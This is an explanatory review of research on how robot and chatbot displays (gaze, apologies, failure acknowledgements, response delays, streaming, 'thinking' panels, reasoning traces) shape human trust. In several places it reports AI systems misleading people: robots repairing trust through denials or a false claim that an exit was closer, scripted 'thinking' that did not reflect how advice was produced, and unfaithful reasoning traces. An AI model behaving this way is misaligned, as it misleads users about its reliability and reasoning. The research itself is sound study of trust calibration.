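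Studies of robots that drive past people in corridors have produced conflicting results. *Seeing Thru Walls* (2021) summarises an experiment by May and colleagues in which people felt more comfortable with indicator lights than with the robot's gaze, and better understood where it was going. But in *Unclogging Our Arteries*, people found a turning head easier to interpret than an LED turn signal. The two robots had different heads and lights, so the results may depend on how well each team designed its signals.

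A cue can also make people more comfortable while giving them less information. *Seeing Thru Walls* summarises another experiment, in which people felt more comfortable when a robot kept eye contact with them than when it looked towards its goal. But a robot that keeps looking at the person beside it gives no clue about its route.

### Faces and gestures without a message

Sawyer's eyes were useful because they pointed to the arm's target. Onnasch and Hildebrandt reported in 2021 that a face on an industrial robot could distract people from their work when its eyes did not correspond to the robot's movements. The humanlike design did not make people trust the robot more, and they judged the robot less reliable. People tend to check a face for information, so an uninformative one wastes attention that they may need on a factory floor to keep clear of the arm.

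In other settings, humanlike movement can raise trust even when it doesn't help with the task. In a 2022 experiment, 40 people played a guessing game opposite a virtual version of iCub, a childlike humanoid robot. Two cups shuffled on a table, and participants had two seconds to choose the one that hid a ball. The ball was on one side 60% of the time, so they could improve their chances by learning which side that was. In some blocks iCub nodded or applauded when they were right, in others it shook its head or punched the table when they were wrong, and in others it did not react. It moved smoothly, like a person, for half the participants and jerkily for the rest.

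Participants could see the ball when the cups lifted, so iCub's reactions gave them no new information about the result. The reactions still affected how much participants trusted the robot. When iCub gave no feedback, trust averaged 71 out of 100 for the smooth version and 38 for the jerky one. When it gave feedback of either kind, the two versions received similar ratings. Either smooth, humanlike movement or a social reaction was enough to prevent distrust, and combining them had little further effect.

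The smooth movements did not improve people's choices, and people took longer to respond, averaging 0.62 seconds compared with 0.55 seconds for the jerky version. Some participants said afterwards that they had tried to work out where the ball was from iCub's gaze during the shuffle, although its gaze contained no clue. The researchers suggest that people may be more likely to look for information in a robot's behaviour when it moves like a person. That would explain the delay, but the smooth movements might simply have been distracting.

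iCub gave no advice and had no influence on the cups, so it is unclear what the participants were trusting it to do. In a questionnaire at the end, with separate questions about the robot's abilities and its morals, the smooth and jerky versions did not differ. The effect on the ratings may therefore have been closer to liking than to a belief that iCub was competent.

In *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness* (2025), people gave higher trust ratings to robot faces with round eyes than to those with narrow eyes, and entrusted more money to the round-eyed robots in an investment game. The most trusted face had small round eyes, and the least trusted had small narrow eyes under thick eyebrows. Eye shape is uninformative, but gaze direction can be informative. A round-eyed robot that looks at its target could therefore help people predict its movements and also make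 them trust it more than those movements warrant.

### A robot that speaks its plan

Some states are difficult to express with a glance or a gesture, such as when a robot is switching between several goals for reasons nobody can see. In one series of experiments, people watched such a robot and then explained what it was doing and why. Some explanations were wildly inaccurate, and many people thought the robot's aims and abilities were far more complex than they were. A live diagram showing which part of the robot's plan was active made people's explanations significantly more accurate.

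A diagram needs a screen, and people need time to look at it. Wortham and Rogers, in *The Muttering Robot* (2017), therefore had a robot say each behaviour aloud when selecting it. This improved people's understanding about as much as the diagram had. The muttering is humanlike, since people also talk to themselves as they work, but the words come directly from the program that controls the robot, so they change when the program selects a different behaviour.

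The comparison with the diagram is similar to the one between eyes and arrows. It suggests that most of the effect came from the information, and that a designer can choose speech or a screen according to whether people's eyes are busy. But the two displays were tested in separate experiments, so a small advantage for either one could have gone unnoticed.

Understanding a robot better does not necessarily make people trust it more. People who thought it had elaborate plans might, rightly, trust it less after hearing how simple its rules are. Others who thought it was wandering aimlessly might trust it more once they know its purpose. *Robot transparency, trust and utility* (Wortham and Theodorou, 2017) reviews the literature and finds the relationship between transparency and trust complex, particularly outside industry. Asking people what the robot will do next, and checking their answers,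 is therefore a better test of whether its muttering works than asking how much they trust it.

### Where faces work and where symbols work better

People read a face best when its meaning depends on something they can see. Eyes that turn towards a button or a coloured square are easy to interpret because the object supplies most of the meaning. Leonardo's shrug worked for a similar reason, since it came straight after an instruction and the participant could guess which words had caused the trouble. The shrug would have been much harder to interpret ten seconds later or during a task with several steps.

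Even when eyes show direction, they can leave distance unclear. In Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch's first experiment, Sawyer's eyes and arrows used the exact positions of the squares, and some participants had trouble telling whether they indicated a near square or a far one behind it, so the researchers had to exaggerate the difference in the later experiments. A robot that needs to show both direction and distance might do better to light up the target or project its path on the floor.

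A symbol is likely to work better when the message is about what kind of thing is present or what mode the machine is in. People have no distinct expression for "wall". They may wince whether they walk into a wall or touch a flame, so a participant could not tell from a wince on Cozmo's screen which had happened, but could from a picture of a flame. The icons in that experiment drew on street signs and emoticons that participants already knew, which helps explain why people understood them without training.

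Modes raise the same problem, because a robot may stand still while planning, while waiting for a command or after crashing. Forethought made the PR2 look as if it was about to act, but a thoughtful pose could also suit a robot that is waiting for its owner to decide. A labelled light can distinguish the three states. According to research summarised in *Seeing Thru Walls*, simple lights and sounds can also convey a message's urgency, but they do not show direction.

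Ebisu and colleagues suggest combining familiar static icons with eyes or animation. For example, Cozmo could glance left to suggest a turn and show a flame when it hits a fire. They did not test this, and their results suggest a risk. If the movement raises trust by nearly two points, people may follow the glance into a fire that they can see but Cozmo cannot.

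## Displays of failure and regret

After a robot makes a bad suggestion, as when Cozmo's glance leads someone into a fire, it can show a sad face, apologise, promise to do better or state what went wrong. These displays come too late to prevent the error, unlike a voice that rises before bad advice, so their value depends on what people do next.

An expression of regret can restore trust in a machine after an error. A report of the failure can also help people predict what the machine is likely to get wrong next. They can learn this from "My gripper slips on wet glass," which expresses no regret, but not from "I'm sorry."

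Huang and Li (2024), in *Trust dampening and trust promoting*, describe calibration as either lowering or raising people's trust in robots. They classify apologies as a way to raise it and information about uncertainty as a way to lower it. Naming a fault fits neither class neatly, because it should reduce trust in the machine on the task that failed without changing trust in it on other tasks.

### Trust that falls slowly

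People may be slower to lose trust in a humanlike machine. *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments in which a computer, an avatar or a human gave advice that gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more humanlike agents fell less, especially under greater uncertainty, an effect the researchers call trust resilience. When the agents also made humanlike attempts to repair trust, the differences between them largely disappeared.

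Whether resilience is a benefit depends on how much trust people ought to lose. The rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a success rate from a past record, gives a rough answer:

expected success rate = (successes + 1) ÷ (attempts + 2)

If a machine has succeeded in 95 of 100 attempts, its expected success rate is 94.1%, and one more failure lowers this only to 93.2%. If another machine has succeeded in its only attempt, a failure lowers the estimate from 67% to 50%. A person who abandons the first machine after one error is overreacting, and a humanlike manner that prevented this would be useful.

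But the rule assumes that reliability is stable. The agents in *Almost Human* were getting worse, so recent errors deserved more weight than old successes. People whose trust fell slowly may have kept trusting bad advice for longer, in which case their trust would be poorly calibrated. By Carter and colleagues' reasoning, an agent's humanlike appearance is no reason to discount its errors.

A slower fall in trust could still bring it closer to the machine's actual reliability if people lost too much trust in the plain computer. *Virtual carers for the elderly*, a review, gives this view some support, reporting that de Visser and colleagues found more appropriate compliance when agents were more humanlike. To tell whether the humanlike cues calibrate trust or only raise it, a researcher would have to compare trust with reliability at each stage of the decline.

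The effect is also uncertain. Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, had 60 people guess the meanings of 96 foreign words with advice from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The advice was right 100% of the time at first, then 67.5%, 50% and finally 0%. Trust declined differently across the agents, but the researchers found little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient. Continued trust in the last stage could only have been harmful, since all the advice was wrong.

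### A sad face and a second chance

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) tracked how trust changed over a series of successes, failures and apologies. Thirty students worked with a four-legged robot fitted with an arm, a small screen and a speaker. In one task it fetched foam bricks for a wall the students were building, and in the other it counted the bricks left in storage.

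In each task the robot first succeeded, showed a glad face and gave a brief spoken confirmation. It then failed, as the researchers had planned, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Before meeting the robot, participants rated their trust at 65.3 out of 100 on average.

| | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After the success and glad face | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After the failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
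| After the sad face and apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause for reflection | 65.2 | 61.0 |

The researchers measured recovery as a share of the trust that the failure had cost:

recovery = (trust after apology − trust after failure) ÷ (trust after success − trust after failure)

This gives 44% for fetching and 38% for counting. For fetching, trust returned to its starting level even though the robot had failed in one of two attempts. For that record, the rule of succession gives an expected success rate of 50%, so the apology moved trust away from what the record supports. The comparison is rough because a trust rating is not a success rate and participants had also read a description of the robot's abilities.

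The recovery was mostly in how people felt about the interaction. After the apology for the fetching error, ratings of the robot's warmth rose from the mid-60s to the high 70s, while ratings of its competence rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s, so participants seem to have kept some doubts about its work. After the first failure, 90% said they would give the robot another chance at a similar task, but only 63% said so after the second.

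No group experienced the failures without the sad face and apology, so some of the recovery may have come from the passage of time or from answering the same questions again. The apology may also have put some people off, since trust fell further after the first apology among the five participants with the most negative attitudes to robots. Several of them said that on a noisy, hurried building site they would prefer immediate action to an apology.

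Morales, Carter and colleagues, in *Interaction Needs and Opportunities for Failing Robots* (2019), tested a robot with and without a face. Baxter, an industrial robot with two arms and a screen, packed groceries for 64 people. When it failed to pick up a cereal box, half of them saw its face change from happy to surprised to sad, and the others saw a dark screen. Of the 32 people who saw the face, 24 helped the robot, compared with 21 of the 32 who didn't. This difference could be due to chance, but the groups were too small to rule out a benefit of as much as 30 percentage points.

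Baxter also showed an angry face when it threw a foam potato towards the participant or swung its arm erratically. One participant thought that the robot had dropped the cereal box by accident because it had looked sad, but that a later failure was deliberate because it had looked angry. The researchers had programmed both failures, so the faces led this participant to see a difference in intention that did not exist. The faces also did not help the participant predict which items Baxter would drop next.

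### Robots that acknowledge a failure

A robot can also show that it knows it has failed. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, asked 54 people to solve six tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot, taking turns to place the pieces. The robot failed once in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles, in one of three ways:

- In a freezing failure, it stopped for 15 seconds while holding a piece.
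- In a planning failure, it put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged.
- In a grasping failure, it did not close its gripper fully, and carried on as if it were holding the piece.

Each participant saw the robot show three levels of awareness, one per failure. With no awareness, the robot continued as if nothing had happened. With partial awareness, it said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the participant to make any necessary fixes. With full awareness, it named the mistake and apologised, and it corrected planning and grasping failures itself.

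Average trust was 6.66 out of 7 before any failure and 5.69 after the first. After planning and grasping failures, both partial and full awareness led to higher trust than no awareness. Neither made a significant difference after freezing, which many participants considered minor and some took for processing time.

When the robot acknowledged a failure, it gave people useful information about the current puzzle. When it was silent, one participant did not know what to do next, and another, after a planning failure, wondered whether they had misread the puzzle. By acknowledging the failure, the robot could tell them that the mistake was its own and whether they needed to fix it.

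The ratings do not show whether anyone learned to predict the next failure. Full awareness ("I didn't fully close my gripper") did not raise trust significantly more than partial awareness ("something might have gone wrong"), even though the message was much more informative and the robot also corrected its mistake. Trust may have depended more on the robot acknowledging the failure than on its diagnosis.

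As with the confused face, some of the higher trust could be warranted if the robot's silence reliably meant success, but this robot also failed silently once with every participant. Software agents that leave obstacles out of their reports create the same problem.

The experiment does not establish whether awareness helps when the same failure recurs. Eighteen participants saw the same type of failure three times (six participants per type), while the other 36 saw all three types. The level of awareness changed each time, so nobody heard the robot explain a mistake fully, make it again and give the same explanation. Tabatabaei and colleagues also did not analyse the effect of awareness separately for repeated and mixed failures.

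The researchers compared sequences that repeated the same failure with sequences that mixed different ones. According to the abstract, repeated failures reduced trust and perceived intelligence less than mixed failures did, but the difference in trust was not significant (p = .36). The robot seemed less intelligent after a second failure of a new type than after a repeated one, but this difference had disappeared by the third failure. The researchers suggest that people may find a familiar fault easier to anticipate, but participants never had to predict when the robot would fail.

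### When to apologise or promise

The timing of an apology may matter as much as its content. *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) tested this with an emergency-guide robot in a simulated office. The analysis covers 319 online participants. The robot led them to a meeting room, either directly or by a detour through another room. A fire alarm then sounded, and participants had 30 seconds to leave the building. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while the official signs pointed to another about as far away.

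In the emergency, 71% of people followed the robot if it had earlier taken a direct route, compared with 24% if it had taken a detour. An apology or promise immediately after the detour did not significantly increase the share who followed the robot. But when the robot waited until the emergency to apologise or promise, people followed it about as often as they followed the robot that had made no mistake.

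The evidence that timing matters is stronger for promises than for apologies. The late promise worked significantly better than the early one, but the difference between the two apologies could be due to chance (p = .089). The wording of the promises also differed, since the early one was to be a better guide "next time" and the late one "this time". Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise about next time may seem empty because there may never be a next time.

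The study also excluded people who could not identify the message they had seen. People who saw no message could not fail this check, so the groups with messages may have been more attentive than the groups without them. This is less of a problem for the comparison between early and late messages.

A third message, "This exit is closer", also persuaded people to follow the robot during the emergency, although the exit was not meaningfully closer. Participants did not check the claim. Like the promise, the message restored reliance without giving good evidence that the robot had become a better guide.

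The best time to win back trust may therefore be a poor time to inform people. A robot that reports a fault immediately lets people correct the damage and plan around it, and it can repeat the report before it next attempts the same task. People who hear an apology during a fire have almost no time to judge whether the robot deserves another chance.

Later work by Robinette and others suggests that too much trust can also be a problem in emergencies. Morales and colleagues summarise a staged emergency in which every participant followed a guide robot that had already made navigation errors, though it is unclear whether they believed they were in danger.

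### Repair with and without the truth

A robot can restore trust even by giving people false information. *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) measured trust through questionnaires and behaviour in a game, and found that justifying a mistake, promising to do better and denying the mistake all repaired trust. If people believe a denial, it can make the next error harder for them to anticipate.

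A humanlike form might make this worse. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robots who goof*, apologies, explanations and denials all restored people's belief in a robot's goodwill more easily when the robot was more humanlike. However, denials caused more discomfort than apologies or offers of compensation in *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025).

Explanations can repair trust while also giving people information about the machine. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), explaining that a failure was an error restored people's belief in their partner's ability, goodwill and integrity. The results were similar for human and robotic partners.

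On average, attempts to repair trust have little effect. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert pooled 22 studies, with 3,763 participants, that compared repair with no repair. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood calls the overall effect too small to be practically meaningful (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*).

Trust is even harder to repair after repeated errors. The World Economic Forum (2023) describes an earlier experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which no repair strategy fully restored a robot's trustworthiness after three mistakes. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite one study in which a promise raised trust more than a simple explanation did, and another in which trust fell further when a robot broke its promise than when it had said nothing. In *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), compensation was the most effective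 response to repeated violations.

These limits are disappointing if the aim is to restore trust, but they may be good for calibration. If a robot has failed three times and nobody has fixed the cause, people have good reason to stay wary of it.

### Testing what people learned

To separate restored trust from better prediction, a researcher can check whether people rely less on the machine for the task that failed and as much as before for other tasks. This tests whether trust has become specific to the machine's functions:

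selective drop = fall in reliance on the failed task − fall in reliance on other tasks

Suppose a household robot carries glasses and counts stock, and its owner uses it for 80% of both jobs. The robot then drops a glass because its gripper is worn. Its counting is as good as ever. The owner might respond to three displays as follows:

| After the error | Carrying glasses | Counting stock | Average reliance | Selective drop |
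|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Sad face and apology | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| "My gripper is worn and may drop glasses" | 20% | 80% | 50% | 60 points |

The specific message is the better display, even though average reliance is again higher with the apology. The apology leads the owner to go back to using a robot that will break more glasses, while the specific message lets the owner keep using the robot for the work it does well.

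How much the owner should rely on the robot after an accident depends on the fault. If the robot has repaired its gripper, reliance on both tasks should recover. If a faulty camera caused the accident, the owner should also become more cautious about the counting. The researcher therefore has to control which tasks the fault affects and whether it continues.

None of these experiments on failure displays carried out the whole test:

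| | Measured reliance | More than one task | Comparison without the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naderi and colleagues | Only stated willingness to reuse the robot | Yes | No |
| Morales and colleagues | No, they measured help given to the robot | No | Yes |
| Tabatabaei and colleagues | No, they measured ratings | No | Yes |
| Robinette and colleagues | Yes, whether people followed the robot | No | Yes |

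An experiment with the brick-fetching robot could provide the missing evidence. The robot would keep miscounting bricks but deliver them correctly, and before each counting or delivery job, participants would choose whether to send it or go themselves. One group would see the sad face and hear the apology, a second would hear a plain report of the counting fault, a third would get both, and a fourth would get neither. If the sad face and apology only restore trust, people who get them without the report will send the robot to count again.

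## Chatbots that show themselves thinking

A chatbot's "Thinking" display appears before the answer, so unlike a robot's apology after a mistake, it could help people decide whether to accept the answer. Chatbots present their supposed thinking in three ways: a sign of activity, a short statement of aims or feelings, and a reasoning trace, which is the text a language model produces before its answer. Some products show the whole trace and others only a summary.

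| Display | Example | What it can truthfully report |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of activity | Typing dots, a pause, the word "Thinking" | The chatbot is working on the request |
| Short statement | "I aim to be supportive" | An instruction that the model is following |
| Reasoning trace | Several paragraphs of working | Text that the model wrote before it answered |

None of these displays directly shows the chance that the answer is wrong. A long wait might do so indirectly, because hard questions tend to get long answers, which take longer to write. But the wait may also be long because the user chose a slower, stronger model or because the servers are busy. A 20-second wait could therefore be a reason for doubt, a reason for confidence, or neither.

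A chatbot's stated aim is truthful only if it shapes the answer. If a separate program writes "I will rely on expert guidance" and the model that answers never receives it, users learn nothing about the answer from reading it. A stated feeling, such as sadness at the user's news, is even harder to check.

### Waiting as a sign of effort

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) studied how people interpret a wait by giving 240 people three tasks to do with help from GPT-4o. Some did creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and others gave advice, for instance to a friend considering a career change. The first word of each reply appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group. A cursor pulsed during the wait, and the text then appeared at the same speed for everyone.

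The server held each reply back for a set time, so the delay carried no information about the answer. Yet people who waited 2 seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful (5.76 out of 7) than people who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). The difference between the 2-second and 9-second ratings is fairly small, about 0.3 standard deviations. People also found the replies more useful after 9 seconds than after 2, but trust ratings did not differ significantly.

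Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, and 14% suspected a technical problem. Almost half said the delay made little or no difference to them.

Longer waits can also make a machine seem worse. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, summarise a 2020 study by Efendić and colleagues in which people judged an algorithm's predictions as less accurate, and relied on them less, when it produced them slowly. People saw slowness as effort here too, but they thought prediction should be easy for an algorithm, so the effort did not improve their opinion of it.

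The evidence on typing dots is similarly mixed. According to *Beyond Words* (2025), their effect on social presence, the sense of dealing with another person, depends heavily on people's previous experience with chatbots. Chen and colleagues report that Gnewuch and colleagues (2022) found that delayed responses had opposing effects on social presence and on people's intention to use the chatbot, and that these effects differed between novices and experienced users.

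A label can add to the effect of a pause. Tan and colleagues cite an experiment in which the label "Analyzing your request..." made a chatbot seem more transparent and raised trust, although it gave users little more information than a pulsing cursor would have.

These results concern impressions, and none shows whether a pause or typing dots lead people to accept more wrong answers. Tan and colleagues did not vary whether the replies were correct, and a slogan has no correct answer. They cite earlier work in which well-framed delays gave people time to think for themselves, which helped them tell correct advice from incorrect advice and reduced overreliance. But in their own experiment, only five people described using the wait productively, for example to reread the instructions.

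### Answers that appear all at once

Most chatbots stream their answers, displaying each word as the model produces it, which resembles a person typing. Streaming is meant to let people start reading sooner, but it also makes the machine's work visible, and people may value work more when they can see it.

As Chen and colleagues summarise Buell and Norton (2011), people who used a simulated travel website valued the service more if they watched it search than if they received identical results at once. Buell and Norton called this effect the labor illusion. Changing how many sites the service actually searched made no difference. With waits of 10 to 60 seconds, people valued the service more when they could see the search, but their ratings tended to fall as the wait grew.

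Chen and colleagues found a natural experiment on streaming in compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. To save money, the site began storing answers in March 2026. If a model had recently answered the same question, the site chose at random between generating a new answer, which streamed onto the screen, and replaying a stored one. The replay was supposed to imitate streaming by pausing briefly between chunks of text, but a software fault shortened the pauses. The median replay took 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 for a new answer.

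Each stored answer had streamed to an earlier visitor, so the researchers could compare votes on the same text shown both ways. Across 265 texts, the same answer won 57% of its decisive votes when it streamed and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters could also label their votes. When a text appeared at once, they were 23 percentage points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect.

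Part of this penalty came from the comparison, because a replay usually appeared beside an answer that was still unfolding. But replayed answers also received fewer thumbs-up when both answers were replays and nothing else on the screen was moving.

Voters may have thought that an instant answer took less work, or they may have skimmed a block of text that they would have read properly if it had appeared gradually. The votes can't distinguish these explanations. They also can't show whether streaming harms calibration, because the researchers did not check which answers were right. Many of the repeated questions were very simple, such as asking for the capital of France, and one question accounted for 19% of the answers eligible for replay.

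Once an answer was streaming, extra time did not detectably improve its chance of winning. Chen and colleagues used slowdowns caused by heavy traffic to estimate the effect of waiting in 324,029 conversations. They could rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the wait. A doubling reduced the share of visitors who asked a second question by 1.3 points, from a base of 22%.

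This is compatible with Tan and colleagues' finding for two reasons. They delayed only the first word, while heavy traffic could also slow the words that follow. A small rise in perceived thoughtfulness also need not change which of two answers people prefer. Together, the experiments suggest that visible work improves people's opinion of an answer more reliably than a long wait does. An operator can release a stored answer at any speed, so neither a stream of words nor a wait has to come from real work.

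### Five seconds of stated intentions

A short statement can be more persuasive than typing dots. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) asked 234 people to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a situation that had upset them. The chatbot replied to each with a brief suggestion.

Two of the three groups first saw a panel that displayed the chatbot's "thinking" for five seconds. One group saw emotionally supportive statements, such as an aim to validate the user's feelings and offer a safe environment. The second saw statements of expertise, such as an aim to rely on "evidence-based strategies" and psychological studies. The third group saw no thinking.

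GPT-4o wrote the suggestions from the same instructions in all three groups. A separate instruction told it to write the "thinking" about the chatbot's values and intentions, not about the reply. The statements therefore carried no information about whether the advice was good. The claim to draw on psychological studies did not describe how the chatbot produced its advice, since people who saw no such claim received suggestions generated from the same instructions.

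The ratings still changed. The brackets in this table show the difference from the group that saw no thinking, in standard deviations. These differences were calculated from the paper's means and spreads.

| Rating | No thinking | Supportive thinking | Expert thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness (0–100) | 35.2 | 49.1 (0.49) | 39.2 (0.14) |
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 61.7 | 65.4 (0.13) | 71.6 (0.38) |
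| Overall empathy (0–100) | 45.8 | 55.6 (0.38) | 52.2 (0.26) |
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.01 | 4.71 (0.45) | 4.22 (0.14) |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.19 | 5.29 (0.07) | 5.58 (0.29) |

Supportive thinking significantly raised ratings of emotional responsiveness, empathy and warmth. Expert thinking significantly raised only the score for understanding and trust. Three of the four questions behind that score were about whether the chatbot understood the person's goals, needs and intentions, and one was about trust, so the result is not purely a rise in trust. Ratings of competence did not differ significantly between the groups.

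Some of the improvement may have come from the wait, because the chatbot without visible thinking did not show the five-second panel. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that a pause of a few seconds can by itself make a reply seem more thoughtful. But the wait cannot explain why supportive thinking made the chatbot seem more emotionally responsive than expert thinking did, since both groups waited equally long.

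Participants' comments show how the statements could affect reliance. One person said the chatbot's thoughts confirmed that it used sources it considered reliable. Another said the professional tone made them more willing to follow the advice. By Liao and Sundar's standard, the statements were an unwarranted cue, because they were neither truthful about the process nor relevant to the quality of the advice. Cox and colleagues did not test whether people would follow bad advice, so the size of that risk is unknown.

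Some participants expected personal, sophisticated advice after reading the "thinking" statements and were disappointed by a basic suggestion. Others found the sympathy patronising or fake. A display that raises expectations the answer doesn't meet may therefore lower trust once people read the answer, at least if they can judge its quality. They are more likely to notice that advice is generic than that it is medically wrong.

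Cox and colleagues describe two related experiments. Schmidmaier and colleagues replaced a mental health chatbot's typing indicator with brief reflections such as "That makes me sad", and people rated the chatbot more empathetic. Göldi and Rietsche (2024) combined a brain icon with statements of belief, such as "I believe that the user stated...", and found that the chatbot matched people's expectations better.

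A statement of belief could be useful if it shows how the chatbot has interpreted the request. A user who asked about a flight to Sydney in Canada could see that the chatbot believed the destination was in Australia, and correct it before reading the answer. A statement of feeling such as "That makes me sad" doesn't help the user catch a mistake like this.

### What a reasoning trace can reveal

A reasoning trace gives users much more to check. It may show that the model misread the question, used the wrong formula or made an arithmetic mistake. Producing the text also improves models' performance, so it is more than decoration.

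But the steps in a trace may not match the computation behind the answer. A model might choose an answer because of a hint in the question, then write a derivation that never mentions the hint. Researchers call a trace faithful if it accurately reflects the computation. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites several papers that found unfaithful reasoning, including *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) and *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). It also cites evidence that correct traces and correct answers are only loosely correlated, and that a trace can help a model reach the right answer without making sense to a reader.

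This evidence shows that a trace can be unfaithful, not that every trace is. A user who finds a mistake in a trace has good reason to check the answer, even though the mistake may not have made the answer wrong. A trace without visible mistakes is weaker evidence, because the model may have left out whatever determined its answer. People also have trouble telling faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues (2024) in which people who saw one explanation at a time trusted answers equally whether the explanations were faithful or not.

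A trace can also sound hesitant when the answer is right. Palod and colleagues give the example of an integral that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, solved correctly. Its trace includes the interruption "But wait", a check of a step already justified and a warning about a condition already confirmed. A reader who took these as signs of doubt, as they might be in a person, would have rejected a correct answer.

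Commercial chatbots usually show a summary instead of the full trace, which puts the reader another step away from the computation. In the same example, GPT-4o-mini's summary left out the interruptions and most of the algebra. It replaced a page of integration, the part a knowledgeable reader could have checked, with the phrase "After performing the necessary calculations".

### Reasoning traces and wrong answers

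Palod and colleagues tested whether traces help people spot errors. They recruited high-school graduates who knew some mathematics, physics and chemistry, and gave them problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow parts of an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

Each person saw eight problems with an AI answer, four of them right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. A correct judgement earned an extra $0.25. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five displays:

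- the answer only
- the answer with the full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace
- the answer with an argument for it, which another model wrote afterwards
- the answer with arguments for and against it, also written afterwards

They defined false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

The results appear below, with d′, the measure of discrimination, calculated from the acceptance rates.

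| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% | 0.16 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% | 0.57 |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% | 0.39 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 |

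This report uses the accuracy figures from the paper's appendix because they agree with the acceptance rates. The main text gives slightly different figures for some displays, including 53.8% for the answer alone.

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a full reasoning trace accepted 15 percentage points more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. False trust was lower with the trace, and d′, a measure of how well people told right answers from wrong ones, was higher. These figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that traces are "persuasive but not informative" and make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The researchers also write that traces significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but their table shows the opposite.

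The description fits the one-sided argument a little better. That argument raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 4. Even so, people told right answers from wrong ones somewhat better with it than with no explanation.

The experiment is too small to establish that traces help. With about 100 right and 100 wrong answers per display, the gap in d′ between the trace and the answer alone would arise by chance roughly one time in nine. The paper does not test that gap for significance; it compares the other displays only with the two-sided arguments.

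These tests do show that people judged answers more accurately with two-sided arguments than with the answer alone (p = .032), and that they were more likely to accept wrong answers with the one-sided argument than with the two-sided ones (p = .017). Neither result is strong. The researchers ran 12 such comparisons of accuracy and acceptance, so one false positive would not be surprising. Simpler calculations in the same appendix also give confidence intervals that include zero for both differences.

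The evidence that two-sided arguments are better than the trace is weaker still. Accuracy was nearly identical (p = .93). People accepted fewer wrong answers with the two-sided arguments, but also fewer right ones, and neither difference was significant. Compared with the two-sided arguments, the trace may have made people more willing to accept answers in general, but about equally able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

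The better choice would then depend on the AI's accuracy and the stakes. If people kept the same acceptance rates but the AI were right 90% of the time, they would judge 72% of answers correctly with the trace, 66% with the two-sided arguments and 59% with the answer alone. False trust would fall to about 7% with the trace because there would be fewer wrong answers to accept. A low rate of false trust therefore doesn't by itself show that a display is good. Researchers should compare false trust rates only between displays that present the same share of wrong answers.

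People's reactions to the trace suggest that it could both help and mislead them. In 56.5% of cases, they said it helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The figure was 83% for the one-sided argument, even though a different model had written that argument afterward. Readers who found a trace helpful accepted the answer 87% of the time, compared with 36% for those who didn't.

That reaction was far too strong. The paper's figures imply that about 45% of the answers were wrong when people found the trace helpful and about 56% when they didn't, so an unhelpful trace was only weak evidence of an error. People rejected many answers whose traces they could not follow, and this crude rule may explain some of the trace's benefit.

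The two-sided arguments probably worked differently. The researchers asked for reasons against every answer, so the presence of criticism didn't show whether an answer was correct. For the integral, the reasons against were mostly slips someone *might* make, such as forgetting a factor of one half. Such a list can still prompt a reader to check for them.

The effect of a trace may also depend on what a person already knows. Among people who said they could not solve a problem, 47% of judgements were correct with the answer alone and 59% with the trace. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, the figures were 80% and 64%. The second group was very small, so its lower figure with the trace may not mean that a long trace distracts people who know the subject.

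### Missing steps and a confident tone

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied which errors people notice in a model's reasoning. Each of the 800 participants saw one example, with a picture, a short description of a social situation, the model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable.

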